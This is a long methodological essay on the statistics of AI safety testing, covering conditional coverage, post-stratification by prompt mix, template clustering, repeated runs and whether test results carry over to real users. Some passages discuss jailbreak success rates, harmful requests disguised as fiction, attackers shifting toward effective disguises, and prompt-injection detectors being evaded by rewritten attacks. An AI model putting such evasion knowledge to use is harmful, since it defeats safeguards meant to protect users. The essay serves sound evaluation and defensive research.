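The Wilson interval contains p exactly when Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. Over all samples, Z has mean 0 and variance 1. Among samples with the same H, its mean is rd. The expected number of failures given H is np₀ + H(p₁ − p₀), and the average over all samples is np = np₀ + nw(p₁ − p₀). The difference is (H − nw)(p₁ − p₀), and dividing it by √(np(1 − p)) gives rd. If the model in fact fails less often on the "hard" prompts, r is negative.

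The variance is smaller than 1 because the mix no longer varies once H is fixed. Only the variation within each kind remains, which is a share 1 − r² of the original. This is exact when H equals its expected value and a good approximation nearby. Finally, X is a sum of many independent results, so it is roughly normal. Given the prompt mix, then,

Z is approximately normal with mean rd and variance 1 − r².

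*Conditional properties of post-stratified estimators under normal theory* applies the same kind of large-sample approximation to complex surveys, treating the estimates and group sizes as jointly normal.

If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the conditional coverage is

Φ( (1.96 − rd)/√(1 − r²) ) − Φ( (−1.96 − rd)/√(1 − r²) ).

The table compares this formula with the Wilson interval's coverage when failures on each kind of prompt follow their own binomial distribution.

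| Disguised prompts out of 200 | d | Expected failures | Coverage by the formula | Coverage from the two binomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | −1.98 | 53.9 | 82% | 82% |
| 90 | −1.41 | 56.2 | 92% | 91% |
| 100 | 0 | 62.0 | 99% | 99% |
| 110 | 1.41 | 67.8 | 92% | 90% |
| 114 | 1.98 | 70.1 | 82% | 79% |

When the mix of prompts is exactly right, the interval is wider than it needs to be, because it allows for variation in the mix that did not affect this sample. When the mix is two standard deviations off, the interval misses the true failure rate about one time in five. A Clopper–Pearson interval does only slightly better, with coverage of about 87% when the sample has 86 disguised prompts.

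The direction of the imbalance matters more to a regulator who wants only an upper limit. Too few disguised prompts make the model look safer than it is. A one-sided 95% upper limit based on the same normal approximation is above the true failure rate only about 70% of the time with 86 disguised prompts, but almost always with 114.

### How large an imbalance matters

The average of Z² among samples with a given mix is

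r²d² + (1 − r²) = 1 + r²(d² − 1).

This exceeds its usual value of 1 as soon as the mix is more than one standard deviation from its expected value in either direction. For small r, coverage is approximately

95% − 11.5 × r²(d² − 1) percentage points,

so undercoverage begins at d = 1 or −1. About a third of random samples are further out than that. In the running example r isn't small, and the point moves out slightly, to about 1.08. Samples with fewer than 93 or more than 107 disguised prompts have less than 95% coverage by the formula, and they make up more than a quarter of all samples.

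How much coverage falls depends on r². Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on 90% of a benchmark's prompts and 20% of the time on the other 10%, for an overall failure rate of 2.9%. It fails twenty times as often on the hard prompts, but r² is only about 0.12 because most hard prompts still get a safe response. In a test of 2,000 prompts, coverage is 96% when the share of hard prompts is exactly right and about 91% when it is two standard deviations off. An evaluator should still correct for this, but the effect is much smaller than in the running example.

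Even extreme clumping can leave r² small if failures are rare. When prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 succeeded in only one of Anthropic's 14 computer-use scenarios, r² was about 0.07. Anthropic made the same number of attempts in every scenario, so the mix of scenarios could not vary by chance. r² is large only when the kind of prompt nearly determines the outcome.

Sundberg found a case in genetics where using an ancillary statistic made almost no difference. The task was to estimate how often two genes are inherited together, from a table that classifies offspring by two visible traits. The row totals are ancillary in the weak sense, and so are the column totals, but the two together are not, so it seems necessary to choose one set. Sundberg enumerated every possible table for 25 and 50 offspring, and found that using either set hardly changed the accuracy of the stated precision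 or confidence. The row totals barely shifted the average estimate, much as H barely shifts Z when r is close to zero. Using both sets together, or the information in the observed data, made the results worse over part of the range. An ancillary statistic is therefore worth using when it predicts the error, and H does so in proportion to r.

### Can Paula win whatever the model?

In Cox's example, coverage with the imprecise instrument was 90% for every true value, so a scientist using it could report 90% instead of 95%. Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, justifies this more generally by treating confidence as a forecast of whether the interval is right and scoring the forecast for accuracy. If coverage given some visible feature is the same for every true value, that coverage is the best forecast for someone who knows the feature. The evaluator can't apply this result to the prompt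 mix, because coverage given the mix depends on the model. With 86 disguised prompts, coverage is 82% for the invented model, but it would be about 95% for a model that failed equally often on both kinds of prompt.

The shortfall in coverage vanishes as the two failure rates approach each other, so samples with an unusual mix are not a relevant subset in Buehler's sense.

Under one proper prior, the two kinds of prompt always fail equally often, and every shared failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The labels then add no information about that rate, so every Clopper–Pearson interval still has at least a 95% posterior probability of containing it. Paula therefore has no plan that wins against every model, even if she can see which prompts were disguised.

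Her position changes if the evaluator can rule out small gaps. Suppose earlier tests justify assuming that disguised requests fail at least 30 percentage points more often than plain ones. If the two kinds are equally common, r must then be at least 0.3, because p(1 − p) is never more than ¼. Among samples whose mix of the two kinds is at least two standard deviations from even, the Wilson interval's coverage is at most about 92% for any two failure rates that far apart. These samples therefore form a relevant subset with a guaranteed shortfall of about 3 points, although only about 4% of tests with 200 prompts fall into it.

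Fisher's condition requires less than this, because it concerns only the case in hand. An evaluator who finds 52 failures on 86 disguised prompts and 2 on 114 plain ones has overwhelming evidence that this model's two failure rates differ. The possibility that another model fails equally often on both kinds is a poor reason to ignore the mix of disguised and plain prompts in this test.

### Correcting the estimate

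The remedy is *post-stratification*: estimate the failure rate for each kind of prompt, then average the rates using the population's shares instead of the sample's. With n₁ hard prompts and X₁ failures on them, and n₀ easy prompts and X₀ failures on them, the estimate is

w × X₁/n₁ + (1 − w) × X₀/n₀.

If p̂₁ and p̂₀ are the two sample proportions, its standard error is

√[ w² p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + (1 − w)² p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/n₀ ].

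For more than two kinds, the evaluator adds a term for each.

Take the sample with 52 failures on 86 disguised prompts and 2 on 114 plain ones. The plain proportion is 54/200 = 27.0%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The post-stratified estimate is

½ × 60.5% + ½ × 1.8% = 31.1%,

with a standard error of 2.7 points. The Wald interval moves from 20.8%–33.2% to 25.8%–36.4%. It is now centred close to the true rate, and it is also narrower. More importantly, its coverage is close to 95% for samples with 86, 100 or 114 disguised prompts, because the mix no longer shifts the estimate up or down.

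Tillé (1998), in *Estimation in Surveys Using Conditional Inclusion Probabilities*, gives an almost identical example with heights. A population has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a random sample of 200 happens to include 90 men, averaging 172 cm, and 110 women, averaging 164 cm. The sample mean is 167.6 cm, while the post-stratified estimate is 168 cm. Tillé also shows that if we could subtract the exact error that the mix causes on average, the variance would fall by the amount that the mix contributes. In the running example this is r², or 39%, so an evaluator who corrects for the mix gets about as much precision from 200 prompts as from 330 without the correction.

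In practice the evaluator has to estimate the correction, and Tillé warns that an unstable estimate can cancel the gain. With two large groups, the added variance is tiny. For 200 prompts of two equally common kinds, chance differences in group size raise the variance by about half a percent. If the two kinds fail equally often, the correction adds this variance with no benefit. According to *Stratified Permutational Berry–Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics* (2025), Holt and Smith showed in 1979 that neither the post-stratified estimate nor the plain sample mean always has the smaller mean squared error.

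### How survey statisticians reached the same answer

Survey statisticians debated this problem decades ago. James Durbin argued in 1969 that when chance determines the size of a sample, the statistician should use the size that occurred rather than average over sizes that did not. Holt and Smith extended the argument to the sizes of groups within a sample. In a passage Tillé quotes, they recommended post-stratification because it "offers protection against extreme sample configurations".

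Rao (1985), in *Conditional inference in survey sampling*, made the link to Fisher explicit by stressing the need to base inferences on "recognizable subsets of the population". In a 2005 appraisal of the field in *Survey Methodology*, Rao described the approach as restricting the reference set to a relevant subset of the samples that could have been drawn. Rao warned that an estimate that is unbiased over all samples can be "very bad conditionally" unless the survey's design keeps the imbalance small, and urged practitioners to pay more attention to the problem.

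*Conditional inference with a complex sampling* (Coquet and Lesage, 2012) starts with the simplest case, a simple random sample, in which every set of n members of the population is equally likely. Once the number sampled from each group is known, every possible choice within the groups is still equally likely, so the sample can be treated as if the statistician had fixed those numbers in advance and drawn at random within each group. If a sample has 20 men and 80 women from a population with 100 of each, each man should represent five men in the population and each woman 1.25 women.

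Coquet and Lesage also drew 1,000 samples of 100 from an artificial population of 500. The post-stratified estimate was closer to the truth than the plain mean in 83.5% of the samples. This test was unusually favourable because they defined the four groups by the quantity they were estimating, which gives an r² of about 0.94. An evaluator can't sort prompts by whether the model will fail on them, so she should expect a smaller improvement.

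### Small and empty groups

Post-stratification cannot be used when the sample contains no prompts of some kind, because the formula needs a failure rate for every kind. This is practically impossible with two equal halves and 200 prompts, but a kind that makes up 1% of the population will be missing from 13% of samples that size. The 16 policy areas and seven languages in Anthropic's main test of harmful requests make 112 combinations. If these were equally common, a random sample of 200 prompts would miss about 19 of them and include only one or two prompts from many others.

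Small groups also make the Wald formula unreliable, because many of them will have no failures. *Post-stratified estimation*, a study of forest inventories, describes the published recommendations for minimum group size as inconsistent, though its own estimates of the mean seemed unbiased over a range of minimum sizes.

The simplest answer is to merge similar kinds of prompts. Another is multilevel regression and post-stratification, which *Survey Statistics* (2026) lists as one of the standard ways to match estimates to population data. The statistician fits a model that uses data from the other groups to help estimate the small ones, then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population. The result then depends on the model, especially for the groups with the fewest prompts.

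An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the number of prompts of each kind before drawing them. *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu, 2012) found that, in experiments, correcting afterwards is nearly as efficient as grouping the subjects beforehand. The larger gain comes from testing more prompts of the kind whose results vary most. In the invented population, the standard error is 2.5 points with 100 prompts of each kind and 2.2 points with the best division, 156 disguised prompts and 44 plain ones. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a collection of student essays, where choosing in advance how many essays people should score in each group cut the variance by 26% compared with simple random sampling.

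The evaluator must then weight the results. About 47% of the responses in a sample with 156 disguised prompts would be unsafe, but that is not the failure rate for the population or for either kind of prompt. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of software that labels grievances in text, says that the pooled score from a similar mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity".

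### Choosing the kinds

Neyman thought that conditioning inferences on ancillary statistics, as Fisher wanted, was essentially impossible to define correctly, which is a more basic objection than a concern about small samples. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin recalls discussing this with him in Berkeley in the 1970s.

Statisticians disagree about what to treat as fixed even in elementary problems. *Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) compares one treatment that succeeded 170 times out of 172 with another that succeeded 162 times out of 171. One standard test gives a p-value of 0.016 and another gives 0.030, and the choice between them depends on whether the statistician treats the total number of successes as fixed. That total is only approximately ancillary. H is exactly ancillary if the population's shares are known, so the case for treating it as fixed is stronger.

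However, a prompt can belong to many kinds at once. It may be disguised as fiction, written in Hindi, about drugs and unusually long, and the sample's mix could be corrected for any of these features. The finest possible division makes every prompt its own kind. Rao's appraisal describes a result by V. P. Godambe that if the statistician treats every member of a population as a separate group, the sample gives no information about the members outside it. The evaluator therefore has to ignore some differences between prompts, and should decide which ones before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer could try many divisions and report the one with the lowest failure rate.

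The kinds of prompt must also be identifiable before the model answers. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) post-stratifies by difficulty because losing the prompts that could not be successfully rewritten in different styles might have made the test easier or harder. It measures each prompt's difficulty by averaging all the tested models' scores on the original version, then sorts the prompts into ten groups. That average includes the model whose score is being corrected. An evaluator who uses this method should leave that model out, so that its own failures don't help decide which prompts count as hard.

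*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also writes the overall failure rate as a weighted average over groups, but it groups responses by how confident the judge is. This may help correct the judge's mistakes, but it cannot reveal an unlucky draw of prompts, because a response's group depends on what the model wrote.

### When the population's shares are unknown

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows w. If she uses ½ when the true share of disguised prompts is 40%, her estimate will be too high by 0.1 × 58 = 5.8 points on average, which is more than twice its standard error. Estimating w from the same 200 prompts doesn't help, because replacing the population's shares with the sample's turns the post-stratified estimate back into the plain proportion. H is also no longer ancillary when w is unknown, because a sample with many disguised prompts is evidence that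 the population contains many, and so that its failure rate is high.

She can often estimate the shares with little work, since sorting prompts by kind doesn't require running the model or judging its responses. Neyman worked out the theory in 1938 for surveys that use a large, inexpensive first sample to estimate the size of each group and a smaller, more expensive one to measure the outcome. If the evaluator sorts 5,000 randomly drawn prompts, her estimate of the share of disguised requests will have a standard error of 0.7 points. This adds so little uncertainty that the standard error of her failure rate is still 2.7 points.

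## Does the interval describe these test prompts or prompts in general?

So far, the evaluator of the invented model has treated her 200 prompts as a sample from a larger population. She could also ask how often the model fails on those 200 prompts alone. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's full report on benchmark statistics, calls performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all potential similar questions *generalized accuracy*. The same distinction applies to failure rates. The share of unsafe responses estimates both rates, but the estimates need intervals of different widths.

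### Two sources of chance

Suppose the evaluator runs each of n prompts k times, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model fails on prompt i. The failure rate on her fixed set is the average of pᵢ over those n prompts. The population's failure rate, p, is the average over every prompt she could have drawn.

Her results vary partly because the model may respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. This gives each run of prompt i a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and W is the average of these variances. The prompts themselves also differ, and B is the variance of pᵢ across the population. The share of failures therefore has a variance of about

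W/(nk) around the failure rate on the fixed set, and

B/n + W/(nk) around the population's failure rate.

Each response scores either one or zero, so B + W always equals p(1 − p). With one run per prompt, the variance around the population's failure rate is therefore p(1 − p)/n, the binomial variance used in the usual intervals. Those intervals are about the right width for the population's failure rate but too wide for the rate on the fixed set of prompts.

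In the invented population, B is 0.0841 and W is 0.1298. With 200 prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs of each prompt | For these 200 prompts | For the population | If every response were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Running each prompt more times can make the estimate for these 200 prompts as precise as the evaluator likes, but her standard error for the population of prompts never falls below 2.05 points. If she runs each prompt ten times and treats the 2,000 responses as independent, her 95% interval contains the population's failure rate only about 64% of the time.

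Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warned against pooling responses in this way. The remedy is to average the k scores for each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of the n averages by √n to get the standard error. Miller also calculated that when question difficulty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

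Some evaluators try to remove the variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Miller advises against this. In one example, a model answers true/false questions, and at temperature zero always gives the answer it was more likely to give before. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run doesn't change. The average score can change too. By the same reasoning, a model that fails on a prompt 40% of the time might appear perfectly safe on it at temperature zero.

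### Fixing the prompts is conditioning on all of them

Keller and colleagues define benchmark accuracy as performance "conditioned on a fixed benchmark". This means conditioning on every prompt in the benchmark, whereas an evaluator who corrects for the number of disguised prompts conditions on only one feature of her sample.

Suppose 114 of her 200 prompts are disguised. The failure rate on this set is

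(114 × 60% + 86 × 2%)/200 = 35.1%.

If she keeps running the same 200 prompts once each, her 95% Wilson intervals will contain the failure rate on those prompts, 35.1%, about 99% of the time, so they are wider than necessary for estimating that rate. But they will contain the population's rate of 31% only about 79% of the time, less often than the stated 95%.

If an evaluator ran each prompt a very large number of times, she would get practically the same interval for the population's failure rate whenever she repeated the test on these prompts. The interval would contain the true rate either every time or never, so its conditional coverage would be either 100% or zero. She can condition on the prompt mix, correct for it by post-stratification and still describe the population. But if she conditions on every prompt, she has to narrow her claim to those prompts.

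Benchmark developers usually write or collect their prompts rather than drawing them at random from a population. Miller therefore assumes that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, much like the imaginary populations that Fisher used to define probability. This assumption gives the 95% a meaning, but it doesn't make the prompts representative. An evaluator doesn't need it to check whether an update made a model worse on a fixed set of prompts, but she does need it, or something like it, to say anything about requests outside the set.

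### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 language models on three benchmarks that measure ability rather than safety: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the simple method of dividing the standard deviation by √n gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

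The study's main proposal is to use generalised linear mixed models, which treat the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a distribution. A simple version for failures is

log[ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) ] = a + bᵢ,

where bᵢ is normally distributed with mean zero. The left side is the log-odds of failure on prompt i. The number a sets the failure rate on a typical prompt, and bᵢ shows how much harder or easier prompt i is.

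Such a model estimates each prompt's failure rate from both that prompt's results and the results of all the others, a method called partial pooling. The arithmetic is easiest if the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution. With a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which has a mean of 10%, a prompt with no failures in ten runs gets an estimate of 0.5/15, or 3.3%, rather than zero. A prompt that fails all ten times gets 70% rather than 100%. After 100 runs without a failure, the estimate falls to 0.5%, because the prompt's own results count for much more.

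Estimates of question difficulty can also show which labels matter. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. In Fisher's terms, the labels make both groupings recognisable, but the writers' ratings were nearly irrelevant. A safety evaluator who sorts prompts by how dangerous or devious they look to an expert could likewise find that the sorting is only weakly related to how often models fail.

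The models also separate B from W. Average scores were roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other with logical arguments to check. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between runs on the argument task. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore spend more of it on new questions for the table task, while repeated runs would help more on the argument task.

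On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, but they rely on extra assumptions. These can fail, as they do for the invented population. Its prompts have only two failure rates, 2% and 60%, but the simple model above assumes that the log-odds of failure follow a normal curve, with prompts near the middle, at about 15%, the most common. With a very large number of prompts and runs, this model would estimate an overall failure rate of about 26% instead of the true 31%, with a very narrow interval around it. NIST says that the precision gains apply when the model is "well specified", and that mixed models offer some ways to check this. In this example, a plot of the estimated difficulties would show two clumps, and the evaluator could fix the model by adding a term for disguised prompts.

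### Mixed models in safety research

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such models, as a way to handle evaluations with few results. They argue that Miller's formulas need about 20 to 30 results in each group, which can be expensive when one task costs hundreds of dollars to run. Their examples also come from public tests of ability. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, the agents always solved some tasks and never solved others, according to the institute's summary of *HiBayES*. A beta-binomial model, which allows for such differences between tasks, fitted these results better than a binomial one.

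HiBayES is Bayesian, so an evaluator must also choose priors, which can matter a great deal when there are few groups. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. In log-odds, each score is about 0.9 from their midpoint. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, but their prior for the standard deviation between subjects makes a value above 0.2 improbable on the same scale. With only two subjects, the data can't fully outweigh that prior, so the interval for overall performance is probably too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it.

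*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a mixed model to attack success, with a random term for each prompt and each participant. After allowing for the AI model under attack, the strategy and the scenario, the variance in log-odds was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants. If a typical prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation above it would succeed about 43% of the time, and one a standard deviation below it less than 2%. The strategy and scenario labels therefore left out most of what makes a particular prompt effective. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) used a similar Bayesian model for 363 prompts and 18 raters, so its estimates allow for chance in which prompts and raters were chosen.

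### Prompts written from shared templates

Many safety tests break the assumption of independent draws because their prompts come from a small number of templates. Each template is a request with gaps for details, such as the name of a crime, which are filled in different ways. A model that fails on one variant of a template is more likely to fail on the others, as with paraphrases of a single request.

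Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same template. It is zero if sharing a template makes no difference, and one if all variants of a template always have the same outcome. For a template with m variants, the variance of the failure count has two parts. The variants contribute m·p(1 − p) by themselves, and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of variants each add a covariance of ρ·p(1 − p). The total is

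m·p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which shared templates increase the variance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the same short proof for repeated answers to one question. If the evaluator draws the templates independently and gives each the same number of variants, the whole test has the same design effect.

Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates with 20 variants each, and the correlation ρ between results from the same template is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the test is only as precise as one with 1,000/6.7, or about 149, independent prompts. Adding variants could raise that number to at most 50/0.3, or about 167, so the evaluator needs more templates to make the estimate much more precise.

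If the failure rate is 10%, the Wald formula for independent prompts gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 prompts, but the correct margin is 4.8 points. Intervals with the smaller margin contain the true rate only about 55% of the time.

An interval that ignores shared templates has 55% coverage over all samples, so Paula can bet against every one without looking at anything. The evaluator has used the wrong sampling model, and her interval fails Neyman's test regardless of any recognisable subsets. Fisher described a different fault, which occurs when an interval ignores the prompt mix. Such an interval has about 95% coverage over all samples, and Paula has to look at the mix to find the samples where its coverage is poor.

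### Measuring the correlation

Miller's paper introduced the standard correction to AI evaluation, borrowing it from the social sciences. Let sᵢ be the score on prompt i and s̄ the average score. The evaluator adds up the differences sᵢ − s̄ within each template, squares the total for each template, and then calculates

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared totals).

If the variants of a template tend to fail together, their differences have the same sign and the squared totals are large. She doesn't need to estimate ρ separately or assume it is the same for every template.

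This correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but by only 1.10 on another reading test. The multiplier was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. Miller wrote the paper at Anthropic, but the ± figures in Anthropic's 2026 system cards match the formula for independent responses.

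Later studies found even larger effects. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation between questions about the same rule was 0.90, so the whole benchmark gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

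Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates, compared with 2.7 points when each problem had its own template. This is a 3.4-fold increase, but the simple design effect allows at most √10, or 3.2, even if all variants of a template have the same outcome. The formula underestimates the increase because it ignores the benchmark's limited stock of templates. If an evaluator uses most or all of them, the score varies little with which templates are chosen. Once the calculation accounted for this, Qiu could predict the increase well from earlier results. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether her templates are a fixed set or a sample, just as she does with prompts.

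Repeated runs of one prompt form a cluster too. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran about 225 safety prompts three times each on four models at temperature zero. On average 14.4% of responses failed, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. If all runs had been independent, only about 63% would have had none. The 14.4% and 81.7% figures together imply a correlation of between 0.68 and 0.84 between runs of the same prompt on the same model. If that range also held for the 61 malicious programming prompts that Anthropic ran ten times each on Claude Opus 5, the margin of error would be about 7 points, compared with 7.9 if runs of the same prompt always agreed and 2.5 if all runs were independent.

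Broadwater also reports that estimated failure rates rose with the number of runs, and concludes that testing with few runs underestimates the risk. But if runs are independent for a given prompt, as the study assumes, the expected share of failures is the same after one run as after a hundred. Extra runs are useful for finding prompts that fail only occasionally, but they don't correct a bias in the average.

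### Clustered intervals in safety tests

Some safety researchers now calculate intervals by resampling whole groups of related prompts, a method known as a cluster bootstrap. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 harmful requests from a public benchmark into 216,486 harmful and harmless prompts in 60 languages. They then drew 200 of the original requests at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the failure rate using every prompt made from them. They did this 2,000 times and used the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

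One model, Olmo-3.1-32B, gave unsafe responses to 13.7% of the translated harmful prompts, with an interval of 12.2% to 15.2%, a margin of 1.5 points. For 100,000 or more independent responses, the Wald formula would give a margin of about 0.2 points or less. It would give 1.5 points for roughly 2,000 independent prompts, which is still ten times the number of original requests, so the variants did add information. The bootstrap keeps the 60 languages fixed, so the interval accounts for variation in the choice of requests but not languages.

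The same model had no failures on the 200 original English requests, and the bootstrap interval for that result is 0.0% to 0.0%. Resampling can't produce failures that aren't in the data, so the bootstrap has the same weakness as the Wald formula. A Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.9%.

Templates make a result of no failures harder to interpret, because the evaluator can't use it to estimate the correlation ρ between results from the same template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting the effective number of prompts into a binomial formula is only an approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model instead, but that model also needs a value for ρ. Suppose none of the 1,000 prompts from 50 templates fails. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.3% if the prompts are independent, and about 2.0% if the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.3 and uses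 the binomial approximation.

She can avoid assuming a correlation by counting templates instead of prompts. None of her 50 templates produced a failure, so the upper limit on the share of templates that would produce at least one failure in 20 variants is 5.8%. The failure rate can't be higher than that share, so 5.8% is also a valid upper limit on the failure rate, provided she drew the templates at random. This limit may be much too cautious, but a regulator who has no evidence about the correlation has little reason to accept 0.3%.

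Random sampling of templates is also a hard condition to meet. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of models that defend people against manipulation, resamples its 20 families of scenarios, keeping all the variants of each family together. With so few families, this kind of bootstrap interval tends to be roughly 9% too narrow, even for a well-behaved average. *Beyond Detection* says its intervals describe variation across the scenarios it constructed and "should not be interpreted as population-level deployment guarantees".

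## Does the interval still hold for the model's real users?

If the evaluator of the invented model draws her prompts at random, corrects for an unlucky mix and allows for shared templates, her interval will have 95% coverage for the population she sampled. Half the harmful requests in that population are disguised as fiction. After the model's release, users may disguise their harmful requests much less often, or much more.

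### The same model with different users

If a share s of real harmful requests are disguised, the failure rate in real use is

(1 − s) × 2% + s × 60%.

The real rate is 2.6% if 1% of real requests are disguised, and 54.2% if 90% are. The evaluator's interval, 25.0% to 37.7%, contains the real rate only if between about 40% and 62% of real requests are disguised.

A larger test makes this worse, because it gives a more precise estimate for a population that her users may not resemble. With 20,000 prompts and the same estimate of 31%, the interval shrinks to 30.4%–31.6%, and it contains her users' real rate only if between about 49% and 51% of their requests are disguised.

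The formula and the sampling model are sound, but the interval is valid for one mix of prompts and shouldn't be applied to another. Her separate results for plain and disguised prompts are easier to reuse. If real users' requests of each kind resemble the ones she tested, the 2% and 60% failure rates still hold, and anyone who knows s can combine them. Without any information about s, we can conclude only that the overall failure rate is between 2% and 60%.

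### Attackers change the mix

The share of disguised requests is also unlikely to stay where it is, because people who want harmful help notice what works. Suppose each of them keeps the approach that last succeeded and switches after a refusal. Someone who sent a plain request then switches 98% of the time, and someone who sent a disguised one switches 40% of the time. The share of disguised requests settles where the two flows balance:

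s × 40% = (1 − s) × 98%, so s = 71%.

The failure rate is then 43%, even if almost everyone began with plain requests. These attackers are not especially clever, and they don't share what they learn. If they shared it, s would approach 100% and the failure rate would approach 60%.

The mix of attacks therefore depends on the failure rates the evaluator is measuring. If the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests disguised as fiction, attackers have no reason to prefer that disguise and will probably try something the test didn't include.

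In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how much a change in the attacker's approach affects programs that screen text for prompt injections. For each of three published detectors, Biswas chose a threshold that would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept it fixed while testing other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. When an automated rewriter that couldn't see inside the detectors turned attacks into innocent-looking prose, the detectors missed nearly all of them.

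This argument is much weaker for people who aren't trying to make the model fail. A teenager in distress doesn't search for the wording that gets the most dangerous answer. The mix of such requests may change with the seasons or the news, but it has no particular tendency to shift towards requests the model handles badly.

### How much failure rates differ

The mix matters only if failure rates differ between kinds of prompt. Language is one of the easiest kinds to identify, and the multilingual test by Neuwinger and colleagues shows large differences. Besides the 200 direct requests whose translations defeated Olmo, they tested 500 more elaborate prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives failure rates for four openly available models:

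| Model | Direct requests, English | Direct requests, translated | Elaborate prompts, English | Elaborate prompts, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

An English-only test would make Olmo look far safer than it is in other languages and Llama look more dangerous. For Gemma, the direction of the error depends on which collection the evaluator uses. She therefore can't estimate the failure rate in other languages by multiplying the English rate by a standard factor.

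All these figures rely on one AI judge, which may be more accurate in some languages than others. Neuwinger and colleagues checked 5,000 responses with two judges from a different model family, and the main differences went in the same direction. They tested only single messages, so their results don't cover longer conversations.

In Anthropic's election tests on claude.ai, Claude Opus 5 had no failures on single harmful requests but failed at some point in 9% of the longer conversations. A long conversation gives the model more chances to fail, so this difference doesn't prove that length weakens its safeguards. With ten responses per conversation, a failure rate of 0.9% per response would produce the 9%, and that rate is consistent with no failures in 300 requests. The two tests also used different scenarios. Whatever the explanation, the 9% figure is the relevant one for someone who holds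 long conversations.

With agents, failure can also depend on the task, the tools and the exact wording of the instructions. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. It reports that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. These tests mostly measured ability. If safety failures also depend on wording, a test that uses one standard wording is a poor guide to how often the model will fail for users who phrase requests in their own ways.

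### Test prompts beside real traffic

For topics, OpenAI has published failure rates from both tests and real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. They compared the results with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These are their figures for GPT-5.4 on six of the nine topics:

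| Topic | Unsafe responses to Challenging Prompts | Unsafe responses per 100,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
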